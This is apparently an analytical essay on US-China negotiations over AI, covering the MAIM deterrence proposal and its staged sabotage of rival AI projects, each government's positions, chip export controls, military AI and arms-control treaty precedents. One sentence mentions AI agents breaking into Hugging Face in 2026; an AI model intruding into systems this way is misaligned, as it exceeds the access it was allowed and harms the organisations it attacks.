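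An inspection that proves compliance may also reveal who is ahead and by how much. Under the race model, this knowledge would tempt developers to cut corners if the agreement collapsed. The safest inspection would reveal only whether a run broke the limit.

### Deterrence without an agreement

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang doubt that a voluntary moratorium could work. They argue that armed forces want the capabilities a moratorium would forbid, and that without verification each side would assume the other was continuing in secret. They expect threats to restrain the rivals instead.

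"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that a state close to superintelligence would endanger its rivals whether it kept control or lost it, so they would sabotage the project before it succeeded. A state that expected this would not try. The paper calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other could destroy it in return. In the four-number model, sabotage lowers the value of racing alone. If a sabotaged racer ends up with 0, a chance of sabotage above one in four makes racing alone worth less than mutual restraint.

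A state can escalate its sabotage of a rival's AI project in stages. Spies first find out what the rival is building. Insiders or hackers then quietly spoil training runs or make chips fail, much as the Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's uranium enrichment. The later stages are open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants, missile strikes on the same targets, and finally wider hostilities. Hendrycks and colleagues think the missile strikes are probably unnecessary. They regard MAIM as already existing, because large AI projects are easy to spy on and hard to protect.

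Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) object in *Against racing to AGI* that this could change. If AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, and the standoff would become dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and colleagues had considered protecting data centres by building them underground, but thought it impractical because construction would take three to five times as long and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars, while hackers and disloyal staff could still get in. This is a fair answer about missiles but a less convincing one about cyberattacks, since digital security can be improved without building underground.

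A rival would probably also doubt the threat. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack that everyone can see, whereas MAIM requires a government to strike first at a research project, based on intelligence about what the project might become. To show that leaders contemplate such attacks, Hendrycks and colleagues note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. But Washington did not attack, and China tested its first bomb in 1964.

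Quiet sabotage has a different drawback. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that training runs often fail on their own, which gives a saboteur cover. But a developer who blames a software bug has not been deterred from trying again. Hendrycks and colleagues also want each side's readiness to sabotage to be common knowledge, and attacks that nobody notices do little to establish that.

Hendrycks and colleagues answer the charge that they are encouraging attacks on other countries' AI facilities by saying that they are describing a form of deterrence, as Cold War analysts did when they wrote about mutual assured destruction. They also propose ways to keep a standoff from escalating. Governments would tell each other how their responses would escalate and build large data centres far from cities. They would allow inspections, so that a rival did not mistake an ordinary AI service for a bid for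 superintelligence, and might install joint off-switches. Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest formal understandings against fortifying data centres, modelled on the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences.

Much of this would have to be negotiated, and inspections would face the same trade-off between transparency and security. MAIM may give rivals a reason to negotiate, but they would still have to deal with that trade-off, which is the hardest part of negotiating. MAIM also does not limit military AI that falls short of a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states adopt AI-enabled weapons and carefully bring AI into command and control.

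## What does each government want, and what holds it back?

Washington and Beijing both want to lead in AI and are building it into their armed forces. When the heads of several American AI companies called for slower development in September 2026, both governments rejected the idea. China talks about international rules much more readily than the United States does, but it also wants the United States to lift restrictions on Chinese companies. These positions leave room for promises about how people supervise AI, but very little for an agreement that holds back research.

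### American policy is to stay ahead

Trump treats AI as a contest with one winner. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he said on 13 September, according to Business Standard's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Nine days later, at the United Nations, he rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026).

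Trump believes the people asking for a slowdown want to stop American progress because the United States is "leading China by a lot". On 26 September he compared their warnings to "hoaxes" such as global warming and ruled out working with China on AI, saying "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (Al Jazeera's *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026).

Before the September summit, Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and claimed that China wanted the same (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). By November he sounded more flexible. He told Fox News that he and Xi both favoured safety rules for AI and planned to work on reasonable ones together, according to a Dutch agency report (Nieuws.nl, *Trump zegt dat Xi en hij streven naar gematigde AI-regels*). His tone had changed more than his aim. In his speech to the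 APEC leaders in Shenzhen, he called AI "almost completely good" with "some bad elements" to manage (Hürriyet Daily News, *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’*, 2026). With that view, he might agree to rules about hackers or runaway AI agents, but he is unlikely to accept slower progress at home.

### The Pentagon's plans

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that calls for an "AI-first" force. In it, he told officials to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not quite do what its makers intend, and to write contracts that let the armed forces use AI for any lawful purpose.

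On 30 September, less than a week after Xi's visit to Washington, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to build and supply autonomous and robotic systems for all the services. It would join 11 existing combatant commands, the newest created in 2019, according to The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *US defense chief creates four-star Autonomous Warfare Command* adds that it would have "service-like authorities". Special Operations Command uses similar powers to buy its own equipment. Each service will also set up a component of the command, as Myers and Tucker (2026) report in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*. Once a four-star officer and a staff in every service depend on autonomous weapons for their work, any proposal to limit those weapons will have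 well-placed opponents.

A general promise of human involvement would not interfere with these plans. A Pentagon directive already requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not require a person to approve each target. The Pentagon could accept the Shenzhen understanding as Bessent described it, as long as it did not become a rule about individual strikes.

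### The chip controls

The United States also tries to stay ahead by holding China back. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department issued a rule to limit Chinese companies' ability to rent abroad the advanced chips they are not allowed to buy.

The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes US licensing rules on remote access to advanced chips. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a company headquartered in China or another restricted country more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. The limit applies to one data centre or to several linked ones. Chips installed earlier can also come under the rule if the data centre's operator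 starts renting them to such a company. Exporters must keep records of the data centre's checks on its customers' ownership, and a data centre's refusal to provide enough information counts as a warning sign. Sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences too, because the Commerce Department thinks buyers there are more likely to pass chips on.

The rule's limit equals about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which credits the figure to TechCrunch. Running for 100 days at 40 per cent of their top speed, those chips would perform about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly an eighth of the usual outside estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. The limit is therefore far below anything that might produce superintelligence. The rule's stated aim, quoted in Johnson's *Commerce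 moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026), is to undermine the ability of companies from "countries of concern" to train advanced models on American chips.

Officials at the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the drafting of the new export rules, according to the law firm Katten's guide, *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Bessent, who leads the AI dialogue with China, therefore also runs one of the departments behind China's newest grievance. He had publicly criticised Commerce for acting too late against Megaspeed, a Singapore company that investigators suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Trump suggested that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, might have waited to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing, and said that he understood both sides (ABC News, *Trump administration moves to block China from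 indirect access to American AI*, 2026).

### Congress pulls in two directions

Many members of Congress want to go further than the administration. ABC News reports that the House has passed a bill by Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, to extend export controls to remote access. Senate bills would let Congress review licences for selling advanced chips to China, have the Commerce Department track where chips end up, and press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on Chinese chipmakers.

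The senators who asked Trump for a safety pact with China are all Democrats, and so are many of those demanding stricter controls. William Yang of the International Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, expects the party to push hard for enforcement when the new Congress meets in January, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, combined the two demands in the September essay that set off the debate about slowing down. He wanted to cooperate with China on the global pace of development while continuing to restrict chip sales so that the United States would stay ahead. An American may see the restrictions as insurance during negotiations, but to Beijing the proposal looks like a request to slow down from people who are already trying to hold China back.

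### China wants rules and chips

Xi usually says that AI must always remain under human control. In the summer of 2026 he was somewhat more specific, calling for "laws and regulations, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems", according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. These are domestic measures, and China could adopt them all without limiting what its laboratories build.

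He has also tied safety to China's complaint about US export controls on chips, which Washington justifies on national security grounds. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July, he called for human control of AI and, in the same speech, opposed stretching the idea of national security in AI or placing one country's security above that of others (InfoCom, *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI*, 2026).

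China's Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 had similarly mixed the two subjects. It called for joint work on testing and managing risks, along with shared computing infrastructure, open-source development and help for poorer countries. China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization the same month, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai a year later. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) names Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among the founders, none of them a leading developer of AI. Xi described the organisation as an answer to the Global South's call, and he offered developing countries 5,000 training places. The organisation gives China supporters in debates about AI rules, but it is an unlikely venue for an agreement with the United States, whose president rejects such bodies on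 principle.

China responded coldly to the calls to slow down. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs answered Amodei on 14 September by condemning fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition", and the state newspaper Global Times called his essay a "Cold War playbook". China's minister of state security had written in a magazine that weekend that some countries use talk of national security to deny others advanced technology. Yet according to Business Standard, the same article called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks. Chinese officials evidently take some of the dangers seriously, but they reject a pace set by American companies whose government is restricting Chinese ones. They might view a slowdown differently if it applied equally to both countries and came with access to chips, but the ministry did not suggest any terms in its reply.

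### "Intelligentized" warfare

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) expects war to become "intelligentized", with AI used throughout reconnaissance, command and weapons. China's 2019 defence white paper said this kind of war was on the horizon, and in 2022 Xi told the Communist Party's congress that the country would speed up development of unmanned, intelligent combat forces.

Decision-support systems are especially attractive to the PLA, which has not fought a major war since 1979. Its newspapers have complained for years about officers who cannot judge a situation, make operational decisions or deal with the unexpected. Software that recommends a course of action might make up for some of this inexperience, but an inexperienced officer is less likely to overrule it.

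The Party wants no rival for command of the army, whether a person or a machine, so it has its own reason to insist on human control. This makes Xi's statements on the subject more credible for the largest decisions, such as starting a war or using a nuclear weapon. It gives the Party less reason to protect the judgement of junior officers, whom the leadership may trust less than software it has approved.

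### How large is the gap?

Trump says the United States leads by a lot. An Associated Press report in Business Standard describes Chinese models as often cheaper than American ones and, by some measures, just as capable. Epoch AI, an AI research group, estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. That is a long time in this industry, but short enough for China to think it can catch up.

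Any limit on capability would therefore hurt one side more. If both countries paused where they are, China would stay behind. If they agreed on a ceiling that neither had reached, the United States would reach it first and have to wait while China caught up. Trump's remarks suggest he would refuse the ceiling, and China would have good reason to refuse the pause. A promise to keep humans in charge of certain decisions or a hotline for reporting accidents would not change which country is ahead, so the gap is no obstacle to either.

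Experts disagree about how much room this leaves. Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may already be close to the most the relationship allows (VOA). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, is a little more hopeful. He told AFP that Trump's confidence in the American lead "gives him more leeway" to approve discussions (The Straits Times).

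Chan is talking about discussions, though, and he considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". He and McGuire would probably agree about treaties. Trump's confidence does seem to have helped the talks, since he approved a dialogue in the same week that he rejected cooperation on the technology itself. But he also gives the US lead as his reason for not opening up, and an agreement with inspections would require the US to open up.

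### Chips as a grievance and a bargaining chip

The controls have not stopped the two governments from talking. Washington announced its data-centre rule on the day Trump left for Asia, and Xi still met him at the airport with a hug. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told The Straits Times that Trump is Xi's "best option", because China needs to stop the escalating controls that other parts of the administration are pushing for. If she is right, the controls give Beijing a reason to keep Trump friendly, and agreeing to talk about AI is a way to do that without conceding much.

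China can also retaliate. Its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures that week. China had suspended its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until late November. The wider trade truce needs renewing by 10 January. If the truce collapses, the AI dialogue could end too, since the same officials run both.

The export controls are a more serious obstacle to a limit on superintelligence. As long as Washington believes it can hold China back alone, it has less reason to accept a limit on itself. China would probably demand chips in return for a cap on training. That would be an awkward trade for the United States, because each chip would help China advance faster if it later abandoned the cap, and Congress may soon have the power to review the licences. The offer is also losing value, since China will give up less for American chips as Huawei's improve. Nvidia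 told investors that by the end of its 2026 financial year it was effectively shut out of China's data-centre market, and InfoCom reports that Huawei showed a system of linked chips for training large models at the Shanghai conference.

### Taiwan and the nuclear imbalance

In July 2024 China suspended its talks with the United States on arms control and non-proliferation because of American arms sales to Taiwan, the self-governing island that Beijing claims. The two sides had held one round, in November 2023. Beijing had also cut off several channels between the two militaries in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited the island.

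But Xi accepted the Lima sentence on nuclear weapons only four months after the 2024 suspension, so disputes over Taiwan evidently do not prevent the leaders from making a promise at a summit. They do threaten anything that needs officials to keep meeting, such as regular inspections or a working group on definitions, because American arms sales continue and China can suspend talks over any of them. If an incident channel closed during a dispute over Taiwan, the two countries would lose it when they needed it most.

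Taiwan is also where the two armed forces are most likely to use autonomous weapons against each other. In 2023 the Pentagon launched a programme called Replicator to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems to offset China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and troops. Jamming could cut off drones over the Taiwan Strait from their operators, which would make drones that can choose targets on their own much more useful. Neither side is likely to give up such weapons while it is preparing for this war. That rules out a general ban on autonomous weapons for now, but narrower rules could still be possible, such as one keeping them away from nuclear forces.

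China refuses to negotiate over warhead numbers, arguing that the countries with the largest arsenals must cut first. Independent estimates in 2025 put its arsenal at about 600 warheads and the American military stockpile at about 3,700. The Lima pledge avoids this dispute, but checking compliance might raise it again, because a small arsenal is safer if an enemy does not know where the weapons are or how orders reach them. China would therefore have more to lose than the United States from letting inspectors near its nuclear command system.

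### Doubts about each other's word

Each government thinks the other has broken promises. In 2015 Xi and Barack Obama agreed that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage, and by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement. China also signed the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran alongside the United States, and Trump withdrew from it three years later. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge of things", according to The Straits Times. But he has about two years left in office, and a long agreement would have to outlast his presidency.

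Mistrust of this kind is close to fatal for an unverified ban on superintelligence, but it matters much less for a hotline.

### Who speaks for the armed forces?

In China, the PLA answers to the Central Military Commission, a Party body that Xi chairs. The defence minister meets foreign counterparts but does not command forces. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, the commission's senior vice-chairman, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of its joint staff. Officers who have seen colleagues investigated may be reluctant to share details of Chinese command systems with Americans. In the United States, the president commands the forces. Hegseth, the defense secretary, sets weapons policy under him and has strongly committed himself to removing obstacles to military AI.

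Two presidents can still make a pledge in one conversation, as Biden and Xi did in Lima. A usable rule for military AI needs more detail, and Trump and Xi would have to order their defence officials to negotiate it, because Bessent and He Lifeng have no authority over soldiers. A limit on superintelligence depends less on the military, because private companies do most of the AI development. Beijing could probably impose a limit on its companies by Party decision, while Trump would need the support of Congress, which is currently more interested in export controls.

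## Which treaties limiting weapons are useful precedents?

The most successful arms treaties limited weapons that a rival could count, such as battleships and missiles, or banned weapons that armed forces could do without, such as poison gas. AI software fits neither description, although the data centres that produce it are large and fairly few. The closest precedent for a limit on superintelligence is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited a technology before either side had built much of it. The Baruch Plan of 1946 is the most useful warning. The INF Treaty of 1987, which banned a class of missiles whether or not they carried nuclear warheads, is a more useful precedent for military AI.

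### Battleships, 1922

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were building fleets they could hardly afford. Charles Evans Hughes, the US secretary of state, opened a conference in Washington in November 1921 with a plan to stop building capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) for ten years. He also proposed fixing the total tonnage of the American, British and Japanese navies at a ratio of 10:10:6, according to the online encyclopedia 1914-1918-online. His opening offer would have scrapped or cancelled 846,000 tons of American ships, 583,000 tons of British ships and 449,000 tons of Japanese ships, according to the blog Arms Control Wonk (2012). Less than three months later, five powers signed a treaty close to his plan.

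Japan had wanted a 10:7 ratio but settled for less, partly because its chief delegate, Katō Tomosaburō, recognised that the treaty would shrink the American fleet too (National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*). Britain and the United States also promised not to strengthen their bases in the western Pacific. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* argues that this left Japan dominant in its own waters despite having fewer ships, and that Hughes made this concession easily because he expected Congress to refuse to pay for the bases. Washington would find it much harder to give up the advanced chips that China would probably want in return for a cap on AI training.

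The negotiators measured ships in tons, so they had to define a ship's weight. They chose its weight when fully equipped for war but without fuel or reserve boiler water. The naval history blog Naval Gazing (2018) notes that no ship was ever in that condition, but the definition worked well enough. The parties had to report new ships' dimensions, but there were no inspections. Foreign observers could count ships but not weigh them, so countries cheated on weight. Naval Gazing says Japan's Mogami-class cruisers were probably the worst violations.

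The treaty capped cruisers, destroyers and submarines at 10,000 tons each but did not limit their number, according to Naval History and Heritage Command's *Washington Naval Treaty*. This gap was a larger problem because it let the powers begin a legal race to build cruisers, which they had to negotiate over again in 1927 and 1930.

Japanese officers who resented the lower ratio eventually prevailed. Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the treaty lapsed two years later. A weaker treaty of 1936, which Japan did not sign, let its members exceed the limits if a non-member did so first (Naval Gazing (2019)). A US-China limit on AI might need a similar clause in case a third country caught up.

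### The Baruch Plan, 1946

In June 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, its delegate Bernard Baruch proposed at the United Nations that an international authority take over the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry, from uranium mining onward. Under his plan, no state could use its veto to escape punishment for cheating. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working.

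Moscow wanted the order reversed, with the bombs destroyed before controls were agreed. It abstained when the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan that December, and the plan was never adopted. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, several of them about the failure of the Baruch Plan. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Zaidi and Dafoe also blame the growing Cold War, excessive secrecy, worries about sovereignty and American domestic politics. These explanations are compatible, but the first is the most relevant to AI. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and stop its research while the United States still had its bombs. Even after the United States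 scrapped them, its scientists would have known how to make more.

A freeze on AI at today's level would put China in a similar position. Superintelligence is a slightly easier case because nobody has it yet, so neither country would be giving up something the other already has.

### A test ban without inspectors, 1963

American, British and Soviet diplomats began negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests in October 1958. Scientists from both blocs had met in Geneva that summer to work out how to detect explosions. Underground tests were hard to identify because they could look like earthquakes on a seismograph. Settling doubtful cases required on-site inspections, and by early 1963 the United States was asking for seven a year while the Soviet Union offered at most three.

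The negotiators then left out underground tests and agreed on everything else in under two weeks. The Partial Test Ban Treaty forbids tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It provides for no inspections because radioactive debris drifts across borders, where the other side could detect it.

Fear helped too. Parents were worried about fallout in milk, and the Cuban missile crisis was only nine months earlier. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites a report that President Kennedy put the chance of that crisis leading to nuclear war at one in three or higher.

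The three original parties to the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty stopped testing in the atmosphere but kept developing new warheads through underground tests. France and China refused to sign, and China's last atmospheric test was in 1980. The treaty shows that negotiators can save a deal by limiting it to activities each side can observe, but the activities they leave out may matter most. A cap on only the largest and most visible AI training runs would carry the same risk.

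### The Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968

By the mid-1960s Washington and Moscow shared an interest in keeping other countries from getting nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) let the five states that had already tested nuclear weapons keep them. The other parties agreed not to acquire any, in exchange for help with civilian nuclear power and a promise by the five to negotiate towards disarmament. Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues think this became possible only once the two superpowers were vulnerable to each other.

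Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that countries without nuclear weapons do not divert nuclear material to bombs. They count eight kilograms of plutonium, for example, as roughly enough for one weapon. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) points out that each country settled the details of inspection separately with the IAEA. An AI treaty could likewise leave technical rules to an agency that can revise them without reopening the treaty.

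At first, IAEA inspectors looked mainly at what governments declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, they discovered that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme alongside its declared nuclear work, and in 1997 the IAEA adopted a protocol that gives inspectors wider access in countries that accept it. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds a similar pattern across three types of nuclear treaty. The strongest systems in wide use have had no known major failures, while weaker earlier versions failed badly. Some cheating may have gone undetected, so this record is a little less reassuring than it sounds. The pattern still suggests that a first attempt at inspecting AI would have gaps, and that the parties should expect to revise it.

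Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them now. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. The treaty is a promising model for keeping other countries from building superintelligence after the United States and China have agreed not to, but a poor one for getting those two to agree, because it let the strongest powers keep their nuclear weapons.

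### Launchers and warheads, 1972

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between the United States and the Soviet Union produced two agreements in May 1972. The first, the SALT I Interim Agreement, froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years, leaving the Soviet Union with about 1,600 land-based launchers and the United States with 1,054. The United States could accept the smaller number because it had more bombers and better missiles. Each side could count the other's silos and submarines by satellite, and each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites.

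The agreement did not limit warheads. The United States had begun fitting missiles with several warheads, each of which could hit a different target, and satellites could not show how many a missile carried. Moscow refused Washington's proposal for a ban with on-site inspection, and offered instead a ban that allowed further testing, which would have let it catch up. Neither government tried very hard to agree on a ban, and the American armed forces wanted to keep their lead. That lead lasted only a few years. Soviet engineers developed multiple warheads too, and both countries added thousands of warheads while the number of launchers hardly changed. Henry Kissinger, who had directed the American side of the talks, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about the consequences.

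A cap on training compute could go wrong in the same way as a limit on missile launchers that lets countries keep improving the warheads. Finke observes that a cap would not stop AI development, because better data and algorithms would get more out of the same computing power.

The second agreement, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, limited each country to two missile-defence sites, later reduced to one. It was based on the argument that a state facing a good defence would build more missiles. American scientists had made this argument to Soviet colleagues for years, notably at the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both blocs discussed nuclear dangers. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, was unconvinced when the US defence secretary put it to him in 1967, because he thought defending one's own people was obviously right, but his government signed the treaty in 1972.

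Missile defences need huge radars that take years to build. When the Soviet Union built one in Siberia, in a location prohibited by the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, American satellites spotted it in 1983, before it was working, and Moscow eventually admitted the breach. The treaty survived the breach, but the United States withdrew in 2002, after the Cold War had ended. Finke notes that George W. Bush justified the withdrawal by citing possible attacks from terrorists and "rogue" states, and a treaty between two powers was too narrow to address those threats.

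### Missiles destroyed, 1987

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Talks began in 1981, collapsed in 1983 when American missiles arrived in Europe, and resumed in 1985. The 1986 Reykjavik summit broke down over American plans for missile defence, as Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* recounts, but Gorbachev later stopped insisting on limits to those plans.

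Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 missiles by mid-1991, 1,846 of them Soviet. Gorbachev accepted the larger cut to save money and to remove American missiles that could reach Soviet territory within minutes. Inspectors visited bases, watched the missiles being destroyed and monitored the exits of one missile factory in each country.

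The ban also covered missiles with conventional warheads. According to Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, several Cold War treaties restricted whole classes of missiles because a limit on nuclear-armed ones alone would have been harder to verify. They suggest the same approach to swarms of small drones that attack people. A ban on only autonomous drones would be hard to verify, but states could ban all small armed drones, including those that humans steer. Armies would then have to give up weapons that nobody particularly objects to, and few would accept that after the war in Ukraine.

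The United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 2019, having accused Russia since 2014 of testing a cruise missile that the treaty banned. Regular inspections had ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. China had never been a party and had built large numbers of missiles in the banned range, which gave the United States a second reason to leave.

### New START and after

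New START, signed in 2010, partly closed the gap that SALT I had left. It limited the United States and Russia each to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers (VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*). Inspectors could make up to 18 visits a year and check how many warheads a chosen missile carried, with the warheads covered to hide their design.

The visits stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. For the first time since the 1970s, the two countries have no treaty limits, no unwritten limits and no talks on new ones, according to *Садитесь, тройка!* (2026) in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. Putin had offered to keep the numerical limits for a while, but Washington was not interested because it did not want to restrict its own arsenal while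 China's grew.

The dispute over nuclear arms control now involves more countries. According to VietNamNet, the Kremlin wants future talks to take account of British and French weapons, and France plans to enlarge its arsenal and has stopped publishing its size.

Putin said that the November declaration in Shenzhen set no ambitious goals and would not force anyone to comply (Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026)). In one small sign of movement, Xi's statement left out China's usual demand for deep American and Russian cuts before it negotiates (Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026)). On the same day, Trump told Fox News that China would stop building weapons if the United States gave up 2,000 of its own, which he called "a hard thing" to do. If he reported this correctly, Beijing has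 set a specific condition for stopping its buildup.

The United States and China have never had a treaty limiting each other's weapons, so they would have no earlier agreement to build on when negotiating one on AI. American and Soviet (later Russian) negotiators could build each agreement on the previous one. New START took only about a year because negotiators could work from the 1991 START treaty.

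### Germs and gas

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. Richard Nixon had already renounced them in 1969, after his advisers judged them of little use to a country with nuclear weapons. The convention does not provide for inspections. A state that suspects another of violating it can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto.

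The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its weapons programme, much of it inside a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat. A senior scientist defected to Britain ten years later, and Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992. Governments spent six years trying to add inspections to the convention, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, partly because it feared inspections would expose the secrets of its drug companies and its biodefence work. Finke notes that no party has ever withdrawn from the convention, though members have little reason to leave when nobody checks whether they comply.

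This is a discouraging precedent for AI. The banned work could be done without enormous factories, looked like legitimate research, and could be hidden in the civilian sector. A promise to keep humans in control of military AI would be at least as hard to verify.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, signed in 1993, requires its members to accept inspections. Members declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and inspectors confirmed in 2023 that the last of it had been destroyed. Inspectors also visit private chemical plants, under rules that the industry helped write. Iraq's gas attacks on Iranian troops and on the Kurdish town of Halabja in the 1980s had made the negotiations more urgent.

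Syria used chemical weapons after joining the Chemical Weapons Convention, and Russian operatives have poisoned people with nerve agents. The convention lets a member demand a surprise inspection of another, but none has taken place, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). A right to inspect may be of little use if governments find it too provocative to invoke.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention the strongest precedents for AI, because both combine legal duties with a permanent inspectorate. They are good models for the inspectorate but less good for the bargain, since the chemical treaty required the major powers to give up a weapon they no longer much wanted.

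### Conditions for success

Negotiations took anything from three months to more than a decade.

| Agreement | Main negotiations | Time taken | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | November 1921 – February 1922 | 3 months | 1923–1936 |
| Baruch Plan | June – December 1946 | No agreement | Never |
| Partial Test Ban | October 1958 – August 1963 | Almost 5 years | Since 1963 |
| NPT | August 1965 – July 1968 | About 3 years | Since 1970 |
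| SALT I and ABM Treaty | November 1969 – May 1972 | 2½ years | 1972–1977 and 1972–2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | July 1969 – April 1972 | Almost 3 years | Since 1975 |
| INF Treaty | November 1981 – December 1987 | 6 years, with a break | 1988–2019 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1980 – January 1993 | About 12 years | Since 1997 |
| New START | May 2009 – April 2010 | 11 months | 2011–2026 |

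Treaties almost always worked better when they limited weapons that could be counted, but countries could still compete in weapons the limits didn't cover. Limits on battleships in the 1920s left them free to build more cruisers, and limits on missile launchers in the 1970s left them free to add warheads. Unequal limits could work, but only if the weaker side could defend the ratio at home. Japan's navy eventually refused to keep supporting the ratio Japan had accepted.

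Lamberth and Scharre argue that arms control succeeds most often with weapons that are not especially valuable. This explains why poison gas was banned, but the missile treaties covered weapons that both superpowers valued highly. Low value seems to matter most when a treaty bans a weapon entirely. Two rivals can still agree to limit a valuable weapon if each cares more about limiting the other's arsenal than about adding to its own. An agreement on superintelligence would have to work this way, because nobody thinks superintelligence would be militarily useless.

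A shock can make governments act quickly, but they may draw different conclusions from it. Hiroshima led some Americans to propose international control of atomic energy and led Stalin to seek a bomb as fast as he could. There has been no comparable shock from AI. Two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the US and Chinese governments were still rejecting a slowdown.

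Technical work by scientists helped make the test ban and the ABM Treaty possible, and of the conditions for a treaty, such work is the easiest to create deliberately. Scher and Thiergart (2025) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that effective ways of checking compliance could help bring about an agreement, as they have before. But the test ban talks took almost five years, even with scientific advice from the start.

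Lamberth and Scharre find that an agreement's legal form made little difference to its success, and that states kept their promises mainly because they feared that others would respond in kind. The first finding is mildly encouraging for American and Chinese negotiators who want an agreement that does not need Senate approval. The second means that a treaty on AI would be weak wherever violations are hard to detect, because the other side would not know to respond.

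### How far does the comparison with AI hold?

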